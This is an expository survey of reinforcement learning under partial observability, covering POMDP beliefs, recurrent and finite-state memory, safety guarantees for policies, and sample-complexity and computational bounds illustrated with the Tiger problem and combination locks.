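# Deep reinforcement learning under partial observability: performance, sample cost and safety guarantees

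## What it means to learn without seeing the whole state

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, receives numerical rewards, and over many repetitions adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The basic theory assumes that the agent sees the state of the environment, meaning everything about it that determines what happens next. But many agents see only part of it. A robot cannot see round a corner, and a card player cannot see the other players' hands. Such environments are called partially observable, and an agent in one must act on a memory of what it has seen and done.

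In the video game Pong, a single frame shows the positions of the ball and the paddles but not the ball's velocity, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. A ball moving towards the player can look the same as one moving away, though the two call for different moves. A second frame would show which way the ball is moving. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a harder case, a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner in its sensor readings. It may be nearly certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

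### From the Markov decision process to the POMDP

The standard model of an environment whose state is visible is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling and colleagues write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$:

- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

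The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An MDP is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP with discounted rewards some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory of earlier events.

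A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds two parts to an MDP, giving the tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$. $\Omega$ is the set of observations, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability that the agent receives observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The model also includes a starting distribution over the states. The environment works as it does in an MDP, but the agent receives observations instead of states. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state itself. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general idea in 1965, and operations researchers worked on it for decades before it became standard in artificial intelligence.

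Notation varies somewhat, and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines observations so that a given state always produces the same one. This definition can still represent any noisy sensor, because a modeller can include the latest sensor reading in the state.

The office robot needs memory to do well. If it chose its action from the latest observation alone, it would do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, and could go round in a loop forever. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness in its choices would help, because it would then at least sometimes do the right thing in each place.

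### History, belief and belief support

The history at step $t$ is the sequence of observations and actions so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The agent can base its choice of action only on this history, so a policy in a POMDP is in general a map from histories to actions. The problem is that the history gets longer at every step.

If the agent has the model (the functions $T$ and $O$), it can replace the history with a belief: the probability $b(s)$ of each state given the history. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it computes the new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

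$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum in the numerator is a prediction, obtained by carrying the old belief forward through the possible effects of the action. The factor $O(s', a, o)$ weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state after the action, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells, so its belief is $(0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333)$. It moves east and does not see the goal, and the belief becomes $(0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450)$. It moves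 east again, still does not see the goal, and the belief becomes $(0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736)$. The agent can now infer that it has probably been at the eastern end all along, although each observation alone was nearly uninformative.

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so an agent that has computed it correctly can't earn more reward by using anything else in the history. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. This equivalence is exact, but using it takes a lot of computation because even a POMDP with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs. Keeping only the most probable state would take less computation, but it fails in general because it discards the agent's uncertainty. An agent that is lost may do best to read a sign or look for a landmark, and it can't tell when to do this unless its memory records how uncertain it is.

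The belief support, a coarser summary than the belief itself, often matters more for safety. It is the set of states with probability above zero, meaning those the history has not ruled out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that an agent can update this set without knowing any probabilities, as long as it knows which transitions and observations are possible. A POMDP with $n$ states also has a finite, though possibly huge, number of belief supports, at most $2^n - 1$. In the corridor example, the support was the same three cells throughout, while the probability of the easternmost cell rose from a third to nearly three quarters.

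### The Tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP comes from the same 1998 paper. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. At each step the agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. It receives 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the door with the tiger and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, the tiger stays where it is, and the agent hears it behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong one with probability 0.15. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

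Suppose that the tiger sounds as if it were on the left, and goes on doing so. After $n$ such sounds Bayes' rule gives

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85^n}{0.85^n + 0.15^n}.$$

| Sounds from the left, none from the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Belief support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | left, right |
| 1 | 0.85 | left, right |
| 2 | 0.970 | left, right |
| 3 | 0.995 | left, right |

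A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. The right-hand column never changes, because the history remains possible under both states however often the agent listens. The support would shrink to one door only if listening were free of error. Opening a door therefore always carries some risk, which the agent can reduce only by listening more, and each extra listen lowers its reward.

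The problem is tiny by current standards, but it remains a useful check because anyone can compute the right answer. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses the problem, with the same probabilities and rewards, to test planners built on large language models.

### What a deep agent uses in place of the belief

A learning agent usually has no model of its environment, and it cannot compute the belief without one. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes a general alternative in which the agent keeps an internal summary $z_t$, updates it by a fixed rule $z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t)$, and chooses its actions from $z_t$ alone. According to the paper, the agent loses nothing by doing this if the summary predicts both the expected reward of each action and its own next value as well as the full history does. The belief meets both conditions, but most summaries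 that agents use in practice are not guaranteed to.

The simplest summary is a window of recent observations. When the observations are images, this is called frame stacking. The Deep Q-Network, which learned to play dozens of Atari video games, took the last four frames as input, enough to determine the ball's velocity in Pong. An agent that relies on a fixed-length window cannot use observations from before the window.

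A recurrent neural network has no such fixed cut-off. It carries a vector of numbers $h_t$ and updates it at each step using the last action and the new observation. The common designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), contain learned gates that control what the network keeps and overwrites. Hausknecht and Stone put an LSTM layer into the Deep Q-Network and gave it one frame at a time. They blanked out each frame with probability one half to make the task properly partially observable, and individual units in the network still learned to respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) mentions two limits of recurrent networks. They must process the steps one after another, which slows training, and everything they retain has to fit into a vector of fixed size.

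Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use a long window of past inputs. At each step, the network computes how much weight to give each earlier input in the window. The amount of computation grows with the square of the window's length. Early attempts to train transformers by reinforcement learning were unstable until researchers added gates. Experiments are needed to determine which type of memory works best for a given task.

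Any of these networks can learn in either of two main ways. In value learning, the network estimates the return the agent would get by taking each action after the present history and acting as well as possible from then on. Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that led to more reward than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how far the policy moves in each update. With a recurrent network, either kind of training has to pass its corrections back through earlier time steps, and for practical reasons it usually stops after a set number of them. Hausknecht and Stone stopped after ten. A network can in principle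 remember for longer than that, but it gets little direct training in doing so.

Although this procedure makes no explicit use of a belief, networks seem to learn something like one. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks by value learning in environments with known models, so they could compute or closely approximate the true belief. They estimated the mutual information between the network's memory vector and the belief, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. This mutual information rose during training, and agents with larger increases earned higher returns. It fell for parts of the state that did not affect the best action.

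Training preserves information in the agent's memory that affects the average reward, but a rare hazard may affect that average very little. The memory could therefore have a high average correlation with the belief and still fail to track some states that are possible given the history.

In some environments, a very simple memory is enough. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent networks whose memory vector changes by a linear rule. When each action only permutes the states, the logarithms of the unnormalised belief evolve linearly, even though Bayes' rule is not linear, and a network with one memory entry per state can reproduce them exactly. Listening in the Tiger problem is an example. Each sound raises or lowers the log-odds that the tiger is on the left by $\log(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$,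 so the agent only needs to remember a running total between opening one door and the next. For environments that are deterministic except for random departures of size $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear memory whose error rate in identifying the state shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, as fast as that of the best possible filter. These results show that a good linear memory exists, but not whether training finds it.

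### Finite-state controllers

The memory vector of a recurrent network can take infinitely many values, which makes the network's behaviour hard to analyse. A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory is always one of a finite set of nodes. It has a starting node, a rule that chooses an action from the current node (and, in some versions, the latest observation), and a rule that selects the next node when an observation arrives.

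Kaelbling and colleagues derive such a controller for the Tiger problem from the exact solution. It listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then opens the opposite door. It needs five nodes, three for listening (with the count level or one ahead on either side) and two for opening a door. It acts optimally without representing a belief. When they lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the best controller waited for a lead of five, which takes eleven nodes. In general, the size of a problem sets no upper limit on how many nodes the best controller may need.

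These controllers are valuable for safety because a computer can calculate their expected return, or their probability of ever reaching a bad state, when the POMDP is known. Pairing each state of the POMDP with each node of the controller gives a Markov chain, a system that moves at random with no choices left to make, and both quantities come from solving a set of equations for that chain. The Tiger controller's chain has only ten pairs. Hudák and colleagues explain that the corresponding calculation for a recurrent network is generally intractable, so researchers usually run the policy many times in simulation and average the results.

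### What the hidden state costs

An agent that cannot see the whole state may need more experience, earn less reward, or lose guarantees it would otherwise have had. These effects do not always occur together.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) sets out the usual theoretical statement of how much experience a learner needs. A learning method is "probably approximately correct" if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the policy it produces after $N$ episodes has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In a fully observed environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the required $N$ is on the order of $S A H^3 / \varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. One could apply this to a POMDP by treating every history as a state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The Tiger problem has only two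 states, but with three actions and two observations, the number of possible histories grows sixfold at each step, reaching about 60 million after ten steps. Any method that learns a POMDP from a reasonable amount of data must exploit some structure that lets it avoid treating each history separately.

The loss of return is the difference between what the agent earns and what it would earn if it saw the state. An agent that saw the tiger would open the right door every time and earn 10 per step. The five-node controller listens 2.7 times on average before it opens a door and still picks the wrong one in 3% of cases, so it earns about 1.1 per step. None of that gap comes from poor learning or poor memory, because the agent could not have obtained the information with a smaller loss of reward.

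In most tasks, though, only part of the gap is due to memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates that part from the rest using the game Battleship, in which a player fires at the squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. One agent is told only whether its last shot hit, a second sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. A better memory could bring the first agent up to the level of the second, but often no memory could make up for not seeing the ships. Such comparisons need care, since Tao and colleagues also found tasks in which a recurrent agent with partial observations outscored a memoryless agent that received the full state.

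Given the model of an MDP, a computer can efficiently find the policy least likely to reach a bad state. In a POMDP, whether any policy avoids the bad states with a probability above a given threshold is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that checking a policy is much easier than finding one. Given the model and a finite-state controller, a computer can verify the controller's safety in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller. An agent may therefore lose very little return to partial observability and still lose its safety guarantee because its memory has a form that nobody can check.

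### Zero risk, bounded risk and test results

People call an agent "safe" on very different grounds, and three kinds of claim need to be kept apart.

A zero-risk guarantee is a proof that the agent reaches a bad state with probability zero. Carr and colleagues work with guarantees of this kind, which do not depend on the exact probabilities. If a policy can avoid the bad states with certainty from one belief, then some policy can do so from every belief with the same support. The proof requires a complete list of possible transitions, so it does not cover any transition in the real environment that the model omits. In the Tiger problem, only a policy that never opens a door has zero risk.

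A bounded-risk guarantee puts an upper limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. The limit can be calculated from a known model. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot on a grid of twelve cells sees only the colour of its current cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving it in place. A four-node controller moves the robot right three times and then back and forth between safe cells. All three moves succeed with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the robot stays safe for ever with at least that probability. This bound is rigorous, but it allows a risk of up to 27%. The risk figure also depends on the unit it is measured over. The five-node Tiger controller meets the tiger in 3% of openings, but has about a 26% chance of meeting it at least once in ten openings. Where there is no trustworthy model, the guarantee can instead be statistical, in which case the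 bound comes with a level of confidence and holds only under assumptions about how the data arose.

A test result covers a finite number of trials, such as 300 robot runs without a collision. Most evidence about recurrent policies takes this form. A test result can support a statistical bound if the policy was fixed, the runs were independent, and the test conditions matched those in use. Under these assumptions, 300 runs without a collision imply with 95% confidence that the true collision rate is below about 1% per run. The inference fails if the agent keeps learning after the tests or meets conditions that they left out.

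## What can be proved about the samples needed to learn

In some environments with a hidden state, no method can learn a good policy in a realistic number of episodes. The standard example is the combination lock.

### The combination lock

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. The agent starts in a good state and stays in one as long as it presses the correct button. One wrong press puts it in a bad state until the episode ends. After the last press, it receives a reward of 1 if it is still in a good state and 0 otherwise.

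If the agent can see whether it is in a good state, it can solve the lock one position at a time, trying both buttons and keeping the one that leads to a good state. This takes at most 40 episodes. But if every observation before the last looks the same, the agent learns from each episode only whether the whole code was right. It must then try half of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible codes to have an even chance of opening the lock.

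Below, $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of states, actions and observations, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that for any learning algorithm there is a POMDP of this kind on which it needs on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ appears when the reward is noisy, because if the right code is rewarded only slightly more often than the others, the agent has to try each code many times to detect the difference.

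The bound is exponential even when the transitions are deterministic and the agent is given help. In one version of the proof, the agent gets a list of memoryless policies and only has to match the best of them. In another, it gets a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the agent lacks information. The bound assumes that the agent has no reason to prefer one code to another, so it doesn't apply to an agent that starts with a good guess.

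### Observations that give the state away

The lock is hard because good and bad states produce the same observations, so the natural remedy is to assume that they don't. For each step $h$, let $\mathbb{O}_h$ be the matrix with one column per state, where each column lists the probabilities of the observations in that state. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call a POMDP $\alpha$-weakly revealing if

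$$\min_h \sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h) \ge \alpha > 0,$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the $S$-th largest singular value. If two beliefs differ by a vector $x$, the observation probabilities they predict differ by $\mathbb{O}_h x$, and the condition makes this second vector at least $\alpha$ times as long as the first. Different beliefs must therefore predict measurably different observations.

In the Tiger problem, the observation matrix for listening has 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.15 off it, so its smaller singular value, $\alpha$, is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$. If the reliability of listening falls to 0.65, $\alpha$ falls to 0.3. At 0.5, $\alpha$ is zero and listening is useless.

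The condition rules out cases where two different probability distributions over states produce the same distribution of observations. This can happen even when every pair of states looks different. Suppose one room has a red light, a second has a green light, and a third has a light that is red or green with equal probability each time the agent looks. An agent that is equally likely to be in the first or second room has the same chance of seeing red as it would in the third. The condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states.

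Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, introduced the condition and showed that both parts are needed. Some locks take on the order of $A^{H-1}$ episodes if $\alpha$ has no lower limit, and so do some if states may outnumber observations. Their example with more states than observations has two good states, two bad states and two observations, so the sensor can separate the states into two groups without separating good from bad.

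In the three rooms, a second look would help. An agent that stays where it is and looks twice sees two reds, two greens or, half the time in the third room, a change of colour. Liu and colleagues generalise the condition in this way. They define a matrix $\mathbb{M}_h$ whose entries are the probabilities of the next $m$ observations, given the present state and the next $m-1$ actions:

$$\mathbb{M}_h(o_h,\ldots,o_{h+m-1},\,a_h,\ldots,a_{h+m-2};\ s) = \Pr(o_h,\ldots,o_{h+m-1} \mid s,\ a_h,\ldots,a_{h+m-2}).$$

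The POMDP is $m$-step weakly revealing if $\sigma_S(\mathbb{M}_h) \ge \alpha$ at every step, and one revealing sequence of actions is enough to satisfy this. The full Tiger problem needs the two-step version because the agent learns nothing about the tiger's new position from opening a door. But it can always listen next, which gives an $\alpha$ of at least 0.7.

Under the weaker assumption, the agent may have to find the revealing actions before it can use them, and Liu and colleagues prove that in some cases this takes at least on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes. A designer can keep $m$ small by giving the agent a way to observe the hidden state. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can choose to measure the hidden part of the state, though measuring causes some harm later. It shows that the problem is two-step weakly revealing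 with $\alpha = 1$ if the state space is finite and the reward depends only on the part of the state that is always visible. For example, a lock with a button that displays the current state would be easy to learn, even if pressing the button caused harm later.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood

Liu and colleagues also give a method that learns any weakly revealing POMDP from a polynomial number of episodes. They call it optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, or OMLE. It works on a set of candidate models, where a model $\theta$ consists of transition probabilities, observation probabilities and a starting distribution:

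1. Begin with every model that has the right numbers of states, actions and observations and is $\alpha$-weakly revealing.
2. Among all pairs of a candidate model and a policy, find the pair with the highest expected return.
3. Follow that policy for one episode and record the actions and observations.
4. Compute how probable each model makes everything recorded so far, and keep only the models whose log-likelihood is within $\beta$ of the best. Then go back to step 2.

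In symbols, if $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of policies $\pi$ and trajectories $\tau$, the models that survive step 4 are those with

$$\sum_{(\pi,\tau)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta^{\pi}(\tau) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta'} \sum_{(\pi,\tau)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta'}^{\pi}(\tau) \;-\; \beta.$$

The allowance $\beta$ keeps the true model from being eliminated because of unlucky data. It is proportional to a logarithmic factor times $H(S^2A + SO)$, which is roughly the number of unknown probabilities.

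While the true model is in the set, the return predicted in step 2 is at least as high as the best achievable return. If the agent then gets about the predicted return, its policy is close to optimal. If it gets less, the observations must have differed from the chosen model's predictions, which lowers the likelihood of models that make such predictions.

The proof has to show that such disappointments soon run out, and this is where the revealing condition comes in. In a lock where each observation gives a hint of the state, repeated failures show at which position a code went wrong, and this rules out every code that begins the same way. In a lock with blank observations, a failure rules out one code. Technically, the proof writes the probability of any sequence of observations as a product of matrices, one per step:

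$$\mathbf{B}_h(o,a) = \mathbb{O}_{h+1}\,\mathbb{T}_{h,a}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbb{O}_h(o\mid\cdot))\,\mathbb{O}_h^{\dagger}.$$

Here $\mathbb{T}_{h,a}$ contains the transition probabilities and $\mathbb{O}_h^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse that recovers a belief from observation probabilities. The inverse can multiply errors by up to $1/\alpha$, so the number of episodes needed depends on $1/\alpha$ as well as on the size of the problem.

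The resulting bound is a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\alpha$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. In the $m$-step case, $A^m$ replaces $A$, and the agent also has to explore more. It follows its optimistic policy up to some step, then acts at random for the rest of the episode, and repeats this for different steps.

The method can succeed without learning the true model. In the analysis of an earlier algorithm, Jin and colleagues point out that some states may be so hard to reach that no policy yields enough data about them. The bound still holds, because errors about a state affect the return only in proportion to how often the agent visits it. This is reasonable when the goal is return, but less so for safety, because the learned model may be wrong about states that are rare and dangerous.

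The approach extends to environments with other players. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies a version of OMLE in which the agent keeps each policy for an epoch, and each epoch is twice as long as the last. After each policy change, the agent discards the first few episodes, up to an assumed limit on memory.

### Why a short window can be enough

OMLE uses whole histories. Practical agents often use only the last few frames, which might be enough for two reasons.

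One is that the window determines the state. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, call a POMDP $L$-step decodable if some function $\phi^\star$, unknown to the agent, satisfies

$$s_h = \phi^\star(o_{h-L+1}, a_{h-L+1}, \ldots, a_{h-1}, o_h)$$

at every step of every possible trajectory. Pong with stacked frames comes close to this. The agent can then treat each window as a state and apply any algorithm for MDPs. There are at most $O^L A^{L-1}$ windows, so the agent needs on the order of $O^L A^L/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times a polynomial in $H$.

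A decodable problem can still be hard to learn. In the combination lock, the agent's actions alone determine the state, so anyone who knows the code can tell whether the agent is in a good state without any observations. The lock is therefore decodable, with a window as long as the episode. Efroni and colleagues use shorter locks to prove that some $L$-step decodable problems require on the order of $A^L/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With two actions, $A^L$ is 16 for a window of four steps and about a million for a window of 20, the same as the number of codes in the original lock. An agent that sees the hidden state in training can avoid needing this many episodes.

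When the observations are images, the factor $O^L$ makes the window-counting bound useless. Efroni and colleagues replace it with a bound proportional to $A^L S \log|\mathcal{F}|$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of candidate value functions that the learner receives in advance. This bound does not depend on the number of possible images, but it requires $\mathcal{F}$ to contain the optimal value function. It also requires a second set of functions to contain the result of applying one step of exact value learning to any member of $\mathcal{F}$.

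The other reason is that old observations may stop mattering, even if the state stays uncertain. Suppose two agents in the Tiger problem start with different beliefs, one giving a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is behind the left door and the other 0.1. After both hear two sounds from the left, their probabilities are 0.97 and 0.78, and after three they are 0.995 and 0.95. The shared evidence has removed nearly all of the initial difference. An agent that forgets everything before the last $L$ steps, and assumes that all states were equally likely then, will often end up with nearly the right belief. Theorists call this belief contraction, or filter stability.

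The condition that makes it work in general is $\gamma$-observability, which requires that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}_h b - \mathbb{O}_h b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma \lVert b - b' \rVert_1 .$$

This is the one-step revealing condition with distance measured as the sum of absolute differences. Liu and colleagues show that the two constants satisfy $\alpha/\sqrt{S} \le \gamma \le 4\sqrt{O}\,\alpha$. For listening in the Tiger problem, $\gamma$ is also 0.7.

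In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) use a theorem from their earlier work. Without any assumption about the transitions, the average error of the window belief falls below $\varepsilon$ once the window is long enough. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of $1/\varepsilon$, divided by a power of $\gamma$.

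An average error of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2, still leaves room for histories with a total probability of half a percent in which the window belief is almost entirely wrong. In the Tiger example, the first sound widened the gap between the two agents from 0.40 to 0.46. For zero-risk guarantees, it helps that a window belief that starts with every state possible and uses a correct list of transitions can never exclude a state that is possible given the full history. It may include states that the full history rules out, which would make an agent that relies on it more cautious than necessary.

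Golowich and colleagues turn the theorem into a learning algorithm. It estimates how one window leads to the next, as if windows were the states of an MDP. To do this it must visit all the hidden states, which it can't observe directly. Reaching every possible observation would not be enough, since one state might produce them all. So the algorithm searches for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined to give those of any other policy. A random mixture of these policies reaches every state that can feasibly be reached. The algorithm then re-estimates the window model and repeats the search, for on the order of $SH$ rounds. Finally, it tests the best policy from each round on fresh episodes.

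Decodability and belief contraction can come apart. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure them separately. Their decodability error is one minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over histories:

$$\varepsilon^{\text{decode}}_h = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_h(s)\big].$$

The contraction error is the average distance between the belief based on the full history and the belief based only on a recent window. Suppose the tiger moved to a random door before every sound. Old sounds would then be irrelevant, so a window of one would lose nothing, even though the agent would never be more than 85% sure where the tiger was. If instead a sign at the start of a long corridor reveals the state, the agent can identify the state exactly from the full history, but not from a short window that no longer includes the sign.

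Song and colleagues prove that, under $\gamma$-observability and a somewhat stronger form of contraction, learning takes time on the order of $(OA)^{cL}$ for some constant $c$. Here $L$ is a window length that gives a small contraction error, and it may be much shorter than the general theorem requires. They also tested decodability on three simulated walking tasks by training networks to predict the state from camera images. Some prediction error persisted, especially in the first steps of an episode. This suggests that exact decodability is too strong an assumption for such tasks, though some of the error could also have come from the networks' limitations.

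### Few samples, but too much computation

A method can need few episodes and still require too much computation to run. In OMLE the difficulty is step 2, which searches over all pairs of models and policies. Finding the best policy for even one known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. According to Liu and colleagues, the obvious way to search takes time exponential in $HS^2A + HSO$. For a problem with two states, three actions, two observations and 20 steps, that expression is 320, and $e^{320}$ is about $10^{139}$.

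The window algorithm of Golowich and colleagues avoids this search. Its time and number of episodes are both at most about $(OA)^{CL}$, where $C$ is a constant and

$$L = \min\left\{ \frac{\log(HSO/(\varepsilon\gamma))}{\gamma^4},\; \frac{\log^2(HSO/(\varepsilon\gamma))}{\gamma^2} \right\}.$$

Such a bound is called quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can plan in much less than quasi-polynomial time in every $\gamma$-observable POMDP, even when given the model. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm could run in quasi-polynomial time while using only polynomially many episodes.

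For the same two-state problem, with a sensor as good as listening and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a window of 29 steps. This is longer than the 20-step episode, so treating every history separately would take less computation. The window helps only in long episodes. With 1,000 steps it grows to just 46, though $6^{46}$ possible windows are still far too many for any computer to handle.

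Jin and colleagues found one class of problems in which the samples and computation needed are both polynomial. In this class, the transitions and the starting state are deterministic, and the observation probabilities of any two states differ by at least some minimum amount $\xi$. Mixtures of states don't have to be distinguishable. The combination lock also has deterministic transitions, so the informative observations account for the difference in difficulty.

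| Assumption | Episodes needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | Order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case | At least as many steps |
| One-step weakly revealing (Liu and colleagues) | Polynomial | Exponential for the obvious method |
| $m$-step weakly revealing (Liu and colleagues) | Polynomial, with $A^m$ | Exponential for the obvious method |
| $\gamma$-observable (Golowich and colleagues) | Quasi-polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |
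| $L$-step decodable, few observations (Efroni and colleagues) | $O^LA^L/\varepsilon^2$, times a polynomial in $H$ | Polynomial in the number of windows |
| Deterministic transitions, distinct observations (Jin and colleagues) | Polynomial | Polynomial |

### What the hidden state costs at best

"Polynomial" can hide a very large number, so it matters how far better algorithms could bring the bounds down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, supply a partial answer. Leaving out logarithms and factors of $H$, and assuming that there are many more observations than states, they compare the following limits on the number of episodes:

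| | Enough for the best known algorithms | Necessary for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One-step revealing | $S^2OA/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $SO^{1/2}A/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| $m$-step revealing, $m \ge 2$ | $S^2OA^m/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $(S^{3/2}+SA)\,O^{1/2}A^{m-1}/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

In both columns, the number of samples grows with $1/\alpha^2$, whereas the earlier lower bound of Liu and colleagues grew only with $1/\alpha$. Lowering the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65 would multiply these bounds by $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or about 5.4. The columns differ in how the number of samples depends on the number of states, $S$. It is proportional to $S$ in a fully observed environment and grows at least as fast as $S^{1.5}$ in a multi-step revealing one, so with 100 states partial observability adds a factor of ten that no algorithm can remove. The paper does not establish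 whether the true exponent is 1.5 or 2.

Chen and colleagues obtained these bounds by building a statistical problem into a combination lock. At each point, the agent has to decide whether a stream of symbols is uniform or very slightly uneven. This is known to take a number of samples proportional to the square root of the number of possible symbols, which explains the factor $O^{1/2}$.

Regret is the total return that the agent loses while it learns. Over $T$ episodes, it can be as low as the order of $\sqrt{T}$ if single observations are revealing. In the multi-step case, it is at least on the order of $T^{2/3}$, because the actions that reveal the state may not be the ones that earn reward. For a million episodes, ignoring other factors, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 respectively.

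### Learning without starting over

Most of these results assume that the agent can restart from the same initial distribution as often as it likes, which a robot or power plant in continuous use can't do. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) instead estimates the MDP of windows from one long trajectory, without restarts. The samples are not independent, because each window overlaps with the next. Belief contraction also solves this problem. If the distant past has little effect on the agent's belief, widely separated parts of the trajectory are nearly independent, and the usual statistical bounds hold with small corrections.

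*Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps of continuous operation, given a revealing sensor whose probabilities the agent already knows. The paper sets aside planning as intractable in general. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up by Russo and colleagues, also from 2026, reached the same rate with unknown sensor probabilities, but still requires at least as many possible observations as states.

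Zhang and colleagues themselves ask when a model that fits the data well must also have nearly the right probabilities. OMLE can do without this, but someone who wants to reuse the model for a different task, or to check a policy against it, cannot. They bound the error of any candidate model by the gap between its likelihood and that of the true model. Theirs is the first such bound for finite data that also covers POMDPs with more states than observations. When single observations are revealing, they assume in addition that:

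- the policy that collects the data chooses from the latest observation alone and gives every action at least some minimum probability;
- each action's transition matrix has its smallest singular value above a fixed limit, so that different beliefs stay different after a step (an appendix relaxes this);
- the agent keeps returning to every state.

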